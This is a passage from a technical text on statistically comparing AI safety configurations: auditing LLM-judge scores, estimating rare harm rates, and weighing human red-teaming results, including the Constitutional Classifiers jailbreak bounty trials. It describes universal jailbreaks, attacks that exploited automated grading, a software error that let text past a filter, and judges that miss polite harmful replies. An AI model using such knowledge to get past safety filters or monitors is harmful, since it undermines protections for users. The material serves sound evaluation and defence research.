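In the main experiment, three combinations of model and prompt sorted customer support tickets into five priority levels. PP-LUCB chose the best combination in all 40 runs while auditing 10% of the outputs. Ao and colleagues report saving about 90% of audit costs, which simply reflects auditing a tenth of the outputs instead of all of them.

The task was easier than choosing between safety configurations. All three candidates were about equally accurate, and the winner led by 0.17 because the score penalised long answers. A program could have measured answer length without any audits. The judge's instructions also stated the correct priority, which an audit was supposed to reveal.

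The 40 correct choices don't test the error guarantee either. Under the published formula, even a configuration that received all 200 tests would have an interval that extends more than 3 in each direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. The runs must therefore have either reached their limit of 200 tests or used narrower intervals than the proof covers.

In simulations with four candidates, Neyman allocation cut the total cost by 48 to 50% compared with auditing every output at the same rate. With a gap of 0.1 between the top two candidates, for example, the cost fell from 1,552 to 809 times the price of one judge's score. But the judge in these simulations had the same bias for every candidate, so its ranking was already right on average. In a separate simulation where the bias differed between candidates, using the judge alone never found the best one, and adaptive auditing saved only about 10%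 compared with a fixed audit rate.

The method did much worse at choosing the best of six chatbots from recorded human comparisons. It was right in 32% of 40 runs, compared with 17% for a random guess. Accuracy rose from 20% when it audited 5% of the comparisons to 45% when it audited half.

In a revision dated November 2026, Ao and colleagues replaced these experiments. They ran PP-LUCB 1,000 times on four simulated candidates with a minimum audit probability of 5%, and no run could stop within 2,000 rounds. By then, the intervals were still 11 wide on average, even though the scale only runs from 0 to 1. The leading candidate was usually a good one, however, with an average shortfall of 0.013, so the corrected estimates can be useful long before the guarantee becomes useful.

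The revision also casts doubt on the audit rule, since an audit that makes one estimate more accurate may not help to decide between two candidates. On the chatbot comparisons, a version of Neyman allocation used 1,539 units, while a method that ignored the judge used 1,133. Using the judge's scores to target the comparisons still unresolved needed 1,098.

The largest saving came from a simpler method, labelling only queries on which the configurations disagreed. Four configurations classified the same 385 banking queries, and all four gave the same answer to 338 of them, so the correct answers to those queries could not affect the ranking. Restricting labels to the other 47 cut the total cost by 82%. A developer comparing filters on stored replies could do the same, because a human label affects the comparison only if one filter blocks the reply and another lets it through. The developer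 would still need other labels to measure the winner's harm rate.

All these results assume that the audits are correct. Ao and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers disagree and may have their own preferences, such as for a certain writing style. If reviewers are also more lenient towards polite answers, the corrected scores converge on the reviewers' biased scores.

### How many outputs to audit

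The best audit rate depends on prices as well as on the judge. Let b be the judge's average squared error for a configuration and a the variance of the human scores minus b. If the developer audits outputs at a constant rate π, the variance per output is a + b/π. With c as the cost of producing and scoring an output and h as the cost of an audit, the cost per output is c + hπ. The product of the two is smallest when

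π = √(bc / (ah))

For the polite configuration, b is 0.075 and a is 0.0525. If an output costs $0.01 and an audit $0.20, the best audit rate is about 27%. But if each test is an agent run costing $2 and an audit still costs $0.20, the formula gives a value above 1, so the developer should audit every run. Reading a long agent transcript may well cost more than $0.20, which would lower the best rate. Selective auditing makes sense when human labels are expensive compared with the tests.

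Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, adjust how much the estimate relies on the judge. For each human-labelled output, their method also has the judge score several unlabelled ones. With a trust weight ρ between 0 and 1, each estimate of the harm rate is

ρ × (judge's average on the unlabelled outputs) + Y − ρF

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 uses its scores fully. The estimate is correct on average for any ρ, because errors in the judge's scores cancel between the first and last terms. With ten unlabelled outputs per human label and the best weights, 200 human labels would be worth about 2,200 for the blunt configuration but only about 340 for the polite one.

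The developer doesn't know the best weight, so the method divides a gambler's money among several weights and bets that the harm rate is below a limit, as in the e-value tests described earlier. Weights that win more get more of the money. In a simulation, the method settled on a weight of about 0.9 when the judge agreed with humans 99% of the time, 0.5 at 90% agreement, and 0 at 70%.

Park and colleagues used this method with 200 human-labelled examples to find the shortest of 25 prompt templates that met an accuracy limit. It consistently found shorter templates than using human labels alone or relying fully on the judge. Its error limit holds for any number of labels, but the proof that it never needs more labels than those alternatives applies only as the permitted error goes to zero. The method suits a developer checking finalists against a safety limit, while PP-LUCB also selects which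 configuration to test next.

Scoring each reply more times does not remove a judge's bias. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) address the problem that a language model may score the same reply differently each time. Their method repeats the scoring most often for replies whose scores vary most, and it needed about half as many queries as the closest practical alternatives to reach the same worst-case error. But they assume that the judge's errors average out to zero. If a judge gives a harmful but polite reply the same wrong score every time, the scores have no variance, so the method would use very few queries on that reply.

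Disagreement between several judges is also a poor guide to what humans should check, because judges can all agree and still be wrong. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), auditing the outputs that judges disagreed on did markedly worse than auditing at random. The paper's own method, which directs audits to outputs whose human labels are hardest to predict, saved 10.4% of the labels.

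### Rare harms

Suppose the harm rates are a hundred times lower, 0.1% for the blunt configuration and 0.15% for the polite one, and the judge still misses half of the polite harms. About one polite output in 1,333 is a missed harm. If the developer tests 2,000 polite outputs and audits 10% of them, there is an 86% chance that the 200 audits contain no missed harm. In that case the correction is zero, and the estimate is as biased as the judge. If the audits find one missed harm, it counts as ten and adds 0.5 percentage points to the estimate, more than three times the true harm rate.

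The corrected estimate is still right on average, but its variance is about 5.5 times as large as with full auditing. To reduce the chance of a wrong choice to 1.6%, the developer would need about 170,000 outputs of each configuration instead of 46,000. The 10% audit rate would reduce human labels from 92,000 to 34,000. Auditing only 1% would require 1.4 million outputs of each configuration and would still take about 28,000 human labels, because the developer has to find enough missed harms to measure how common they are.

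False alarms can also reverse the ranking at these rates. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the blunt configuration's harmless outputs and 0.9% of the polite one's, the measured rates would be 1.10% and 1.05%, even if it caught every harmful output. False alarms take much less work to correct than missed harms, because people would have to check only the 35 or so outputs flagged among 3,200.

To find missed harms with less human review, the developer could audit a larger share of the outputs to which a second judge gives a slightly raised score, and a small random sample of the rest. The developer could also measure the miss rate with planted examples. Reviewers would rewrite 100 known harmful replies in the polite configuration's style and count how many the judge misses. If it misses about 50, the developer can estimate the configuration's true rate of harm by doubling the rate the judge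 caught. This takes far fewer human labels than waiting for missed harms to appear in random audits, but it works only if the planted replies are as hard to detect as the real ones.

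## Red-teaming by people: comparing defences under unequal effort

Even with a perfectly accurate judge, a comparison is unfair if one configuration faces better attackers than another. This is a common problem in *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its failures. Stored prompts are the same for every configuration, but people get better at attacking with practice, so a configuration tested in a person's twentieth hour faces a more skilled attacker than one tested in the first.

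### Why an hour of red-teaming is not an independent draw

Attackers apply what they learn from one configuration to the next. Suppose ten people attack configuration A for ten hours each and then do the same to B, which is equally safe. If each person's chance of finding a vulnerability is 1% per hour on A and, after that practice, 2% per hour on B, they will find one vulnerability in A and two in B on average, and B will look twice as bad only because it was tested second.

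Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose a group of 20 includes two experts, who each have a 50% chance of breaking either configuration, while the other 18 each have a 1% chance. If ten people attack each configuration and both experts work on A, on average about 1.1 attackers will break A and 0.1 will break B.

Rewards affect the results too. Attackers who can choose their target will prefer the configuration that looks easiest, and many will stop or switch once they have earned the bounty. Many people may then attack the weaker configuration briefly, while a few persistent attackers work on the stronger one.

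*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts whole sessions instead of single prompts. An attacker keeps trying until one attempt works or all have failed, and the defence's score is the share of attackers who never succeed. For a fair comparison, sessions also need the same time limit.

Treating every prompt as a separate test greatly overstates the evidence. Kaur gives the usual correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per session and ρ is the correlation between results in the same session. If 32 attackers send 100 prompts each and ρ is 0.1, their 3,200 prompts are equivalent to about 294 independent tests. Kaur describes this as a rough approximation and counts an adaptive campaign as a single test.

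### Random assignment, rotation and equal effort

Assigning attackers to configurations at random prevents them from choosing the easier target, but it balances skill only on average. In the example with two experts, both would be assigned to the same configuration 47% of the time. The developer can avoid this by pairing attackers with similar records and randomly splitting each pair between the configurations.

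Alternatively, everyone can attack every configuration, in different orders. With four configurations, four groups could use this rotation:

| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each configuration appears once in every position and directly follows each of the others once. In the earlier example with two configurations, if half the attackers started with B, both configurations would average 1.5 vulnerabilities.

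Rotation does not help if practice carries over unevenly. Attackers may learn more from a strict configuration than from a lax one, and the configuration they attack next will then seem less secure than it is. The developer can check this by comparing configurations on results from the first period only, when nobody has practised, but with four configurations that leaves a quarter of the data.

Equal effort means the same hours, target questions, rewards and feedback for every configuration. The tests should also run at the same time, so that a newly published attack does not affect only the later ones. If attackers share discoveries during the test, 20 people may provide little more information than one. Even a well-designed test measures only how well the configurations resist attacks by the kind of people who took part.

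### The 2025 trials

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed record of red-teaming against several defences. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a forbidden field. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively participated. No reported jailbreak drew answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

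Sharma and colleagues estimate the effort behind that result at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and warn that the estimate relies partly on attackers' own reports. Attackers earned money once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to improve it further. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the automated grading more than in the filters. The filters were too strict to deploy because they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

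A public trial of a later version shows that the length of a test can matter a lot. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it over a week. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day trial would have recorded no successes. Four people did so on the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If success had been equally likely every day, the chance of all four falling on the last two days would have been less than 1%. Learning is a plausible explanation, but Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day.

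### Four systems and 21 vulnerabilities

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report red-teaming results for four systems:

- The *last-generation* system has one filter for requests and another for replies.
- The *exchange classifier* reads each reply together with the request.
- The *two-stage* system uses a cheap filter to decide which conversations a more expensive one should examine.
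- The *production-grade* system replaces the cheap filter with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and combines the probe's score with that of the second filter.

They count an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. Because the systems received different amounts of red-teaming, they compare vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The table gives rates per million queries to avoid very small numbers. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, which assume every query has the same small, independent chance of revealing a vulnerability.

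| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval | Chance of so few if no safer than the last generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | – |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 25% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 11% |
| Production-grade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 15% |

The first two systems illustrate how the last column is calculated. They had 15 vulnerabilities between them, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of their combined queries. If both systems were equally vulnerable, each vulnerability would have a 24.5% chance of being in the exchange classifier, and the classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 about 25% of the time.

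No single newer system is clearly better than the old one. The exchange classifier's rate could plausibly be anywhere from a twentieth of the old system's rate to twice that rate, and the production-grade system's from under a hundredth to 1.8 times. The counts also don't separate the newer systems from each other. If the production-grade and two-stage systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the production-grade one would occur about half the time.

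Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against 13 in 695,000. A difference this large in their favour would occur about 4.5% of the time if the rates were equal. That suggests the newer designs are better as a group, but the calculation still assumes that queries are independent. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many people found the 13 vulnerabilities, and if a few experts found most of them, the real uncertainty is larger.

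Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the production-grade system as substantially more robust than the original and as having the lowest rate of successful attacks the company has tested. Its measured rate was the lowest, but the counts are too small to establish that it is substantially more robust. A developer would need about 1.75 million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between the first two systems with a one-sided 5% test, and all four systems together received about 1.7 million.

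A developer could still reasonably choose the production-grade system, given some evidence that it is not much less safe. Its filters add only 3.5% as much computation as the last generation's, and it refuses 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.073%.

### Hours to discovery

The number of queries is a poor measure of effort because attackers can send queries automatically. The production-grade system received about 114 queries per hour, or one every 32 seconds. A script that sends twice as many queries to find the same vulnerability halves the measured number of vulnerabilities per query.

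The minimum time to discovery also depends heavily on the number of discoveries, which makes it hard to compare between systems. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the production-grade system had the longest minimum time of any system, at 30 hours, but only one vulnerability was found in it. If discovery times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 discoveries will take 2.3 hours on average, whereas a single discovery will take 30.

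Averages over successful attackers also leave out the time spent by those who failed. Suppose five people have up to 20 hours each, and one succeeds after 10 hours while the other four use all 20 without success. The average time of the successful attackers is 10 hours, but the group spent 90 hours on one discovery. For the production-grade system, the total was about 1,736 hours for one discovery. A Poisson interval for the true rate runs from one discovery per 310 hours to one per 69,000.

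Universal jailbreaks are rarer still. Attackers found four against the last-generation system, one against the exchange classifier and none against the other two. If the last-generation and production-grade systems were equally vulnerable, there would be a 37% chance of all four being found in the older one. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, with considerable effort and automated tools. The programme's failure to find any there therefore reflected the limits of its participants and their methods as well as the strength of the system.

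### Do the four rates measure the same thing?

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. *Conceptual coherence* means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. *Measurement validity* means that each measured rate is a good estimate of its quantity. To check conceptual coherence, a developer has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue, and the circumstances they work in, such as their resources and information.

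The published comparison behind the earlier example of 392 attempts against one reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for its rival. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three. In their own experiment, repeating each unaltered request 50 times succeeded on 83% of requests to one model. The best of 17 specialised methods in an earlier study had achieved 88%, although with a different judge.

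A comparison of two systems' attack success rates can be invalid even when the judge is equally accurate for both. Suppose half the attacks on each system truly succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On one system, it catches 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the other, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures, so the measured rate is 46%. The recommended practice is therefore to report the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method.

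The four Constitutional Classifiers trials meet the first condition only in part. The definition of a vulnerability stayed the same, but Anthropic replaced four of the eight target questions before testing the two-stage system. Questions can vary greatly in difficulty, and in the 2025 trial attackers answered the hardest one in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. Anthropic also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower attacks, and gave attackers sample questions with their marking schemes. These changes could have made attackers more effective or led them to ignore partial successes.

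The cleaner comparisons are therefore between the first two systems and between the last two, and neither shows a clear difference. The two systems in each pair also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little for the first pair because a system's robustness depends mostly on its filters.

The rule for counting queries may add another bias. It counts only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries blocked, to exclude people who were not really attacking. A stricter filter blocks more queries, so more users pass the 5% threshold and have their queries counted. This lowers the measured vulnerability rate even if the filter stops no additional attacks.

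### How much a failed campaign proves

Kaur provides a way to weigh red-teaming that finds nothing. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After n independent campaigns have all failed, the odds that the system is unsafe change by a factor of

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

In Kaur's earlier illustration, with q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 10%, one failed campaign divides the odds by 9 and two divide them by 81. If q₀ were 85%, five failed campaigns would divide the odds by only about 7.6. Kaur does not estimate these rates for any real team.

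To measure q₁, the developer needs a *positive control*, a system known to be unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their attackers succeed against them. A developer comparing configurations could add an unfiltered one to the rotation. If an attacker can't break the unfiltered configuration, their failures against the others are only weak evidence that those are safe.

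How much evidence is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. If deploying an unsafe system is L times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and O is the initial odds that it is unsafe, the evidence must multiply those odds by at most

τ = 1 / (L × O)

For L = 100 and even odds, τ is 1%, and three failed campaigns of the first kind would be enough to meet this standard. With fixed prompts, it takes 915 harmless replies to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% to the same standard, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. In general, if the acceptable rate is r times the elevated rate and the developer can run N prompts, a run with no harmful replies can meet the standard only when the elevated rate is above roughly −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

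Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful reply. The two carry equal evidence when the elevated rate is approximately

ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this is 0.13%. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, a clean result divides the odds that the system is unsafe by 1.3, and one harmful reply multiplies them by 1.5. If the elevated rate is 1%, a clean result divides the odds by about 14. Seeing only one harmful reply also lowers them, by a factor of about 7, because an unsafe system would produce about five in 520. Kaur describes the clean result as outweighing a single failure at this rate, but both are evidence of safety.

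Current practice falls well short of these standards. The eight test suites that Kaur examined have only a 15 to 59% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Nine public reports on leading models gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials for only one result, and gave the correlation between trials for none. For example, the report on Claude 2 lists 4 problem prompts out of 328, but the testers sampled five replies to each, so readers cannot work out the rate per reply. Kaur's reporting template includes the unit of testing, the number of independent trials, the correlation and the results on a positive control. Cunningham and colleagues publish exact counts, which is better than most, but not the number of independent campaigns behind them.

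### Theory for results that change during testing

The standard guarantees for sequential halving assume that a configuration's harm rate stays the same. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) replaces this with the weaker assumption that each configuration's measured loss eventually settles. In red-teaming, the loss could be the share of target questions that attackers have broken so far, which stops rising when they run out of ideas.

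Let γ(t) be the largest distance of any configuration's loss from its final value after t units of testing, and γ⁻¹(x) the testing needed to bring that distance down to x. With Δᵢ as the gap in final loss between the configuration in position i and the best one, halving finds the best of K configurations if the budget exceeds

2⌈log₂ K⌉ × the largest value of i(1 + γ⁻¹(Δᵢ/2)), for i from 2 to K

An equal split succeeds with a budget of K × γ⁻¹(Δ₂/2), and in the worst case it needs that much. If the distance shrinks as 1/√t, the running example needs a budget of 25,616 for halving and 25,600 for the equal split, so halving has no proven advantage with 16 candidates. When the final values are evenly spaced and losses settle roughly as 1/t, the required budget grows approximately as 4K log₂ K for halving and K² for the equal split. These are equal for 16 candidates, but for 1,000 the equal split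 needs 25 times as much as halving.

The developer cannot tell from the results whether the budget was large enough, because a loss that looks stable may still change. In the public trial of Constitutional Classifiers, the number of people who had answered all eight questions stayed at zero for five days. Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that halving can never do much worse than an equal split, but if the losses settle slowly, both methods can choose a configuration much worse than the best one.

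Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Best of both worlds*, drop even the assumption that results settle. In their model, an adversary decides in advance what every configuration would score in every round, and the goal is to find the one with the best total. A method that eliminates candidates can fail badly here, because the adversary can make the best one look poor in the early rounds. Picking a configuration at random for every test is safer, and its error is at most

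K × exp(−3TΔ² / (28K))

where Δ is the smallest gap. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor in the exponent, at least when there are thousands of candidates. In the running example, the bound falls to 5% only at about 345,000 tests.

A developer might hope for a method that is as good as halving when results are stable and as good as random testing when they are not. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved that no method can achieve both in general. The difficulty for a robust method depends on

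(1/Δ₁) × the largest value of j/Δⱼ

where Δ₁ is the smallest gap and Δⱼ is the gap in position j. For the running example this is 1,600, compared with 800 for halving with stable harm rates and 6,400 for the equal split. Ignoring constants and logarithms, protection against changing results therefore about doubles the number of tests.

Their algorithm, P1, nearly matches that limit. Before each test, it ranks the configurations and picks one with probability proportional to 1 for the first, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. With 16 configurations, the leader gets about 30% of the tests and the last one about 2%, so none drops out. P1 uses the inverse-propensity weighting described earlier to correct for testing some configurations more than others. In the running example, its proven error bound for stable harm rates falls to 5% only after about 144 million tests, so P1 is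 more useful as a design idea than for its guarantee.

Both papers assume that results do not depend on what the developer tested earlier. This assumption still holds if a new attack becomes public halfway through the trial, and it supports choosing a configuration at random for each session. It fails if attackers practise on A and then use what they learned on B. *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2023) comes closer to this case, because each option's expected reward rises with use. But it looks for the option with the highest final reward, whereas the developer wants the configuration that attackers break least often after they have had time to learn.

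### Strong attacks on a few finalists, or a broad screen first

Expert attackers can take tens of hours to find one serious vulnerability, which is a good reason to give them only a few configurations. Suppose a developer has 400 expert hours, and experts find a vulnerability every 100 hours in one configuration and every 50 hours in another. If these are the only two finalists, each gets 200 hours, and the developer will pick the worse one about 21% of the time. If the developer spreads the hours evenly over 16 configurations, each gets 25. In a comparison of the same two, the developer would then pick the worse one about 41% of the time, mostly because experts would often find no vulnerabilities in either.

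Strong attacks can also reveal problems that weaker tests miss, as when outside experts broke the two-stage system. Some of these problems are in the software around the filter. In the 2025 trial, one apparent universal jailbreak succeeded because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged the reply. A developer should therefore have experts attack the complete system, with the same software that users will reach.

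A broad screen makes it less likely that experts will waste their time on finalists that are all bad, which can easily happen if the developer picks finalists at random. In the running example, two rounds of sequential halving would cut the field to four configurations with 1,600 automated tests and almost never drop the best configuration. This works only if the automated tests rank the configurations in roughly the same order as strong attackers would.

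Cunningham and colleagues used a version of this plan. They first set each candidate's threshold to refuse 0.1% of a public set of ordinary conversations, so that a filter could not score better by refusing more. They then compared probes and filters on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, and saved human effort for complete systems. But human red-teamers wrote the recorded attacks against earlier systems, which gives new designs an unfair advantage. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that relying on automated tests alone can produce filters that overfit a limited set of cases.

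For 16 configurations, a broad screen followed by strong attacks on two to four finalists seems better. The finalists should include different kinds of defence, because system prompts that differ only in wording probably share the same weaknesses. If time allows, the developer can also have the experts attack one randomly chosen configuration that the screen rejected. If it withstands their attacks as well as the finalists do, the screen may have measured something other than resistance to strong attackers, and the developer should reconsider the other rejected candidates.
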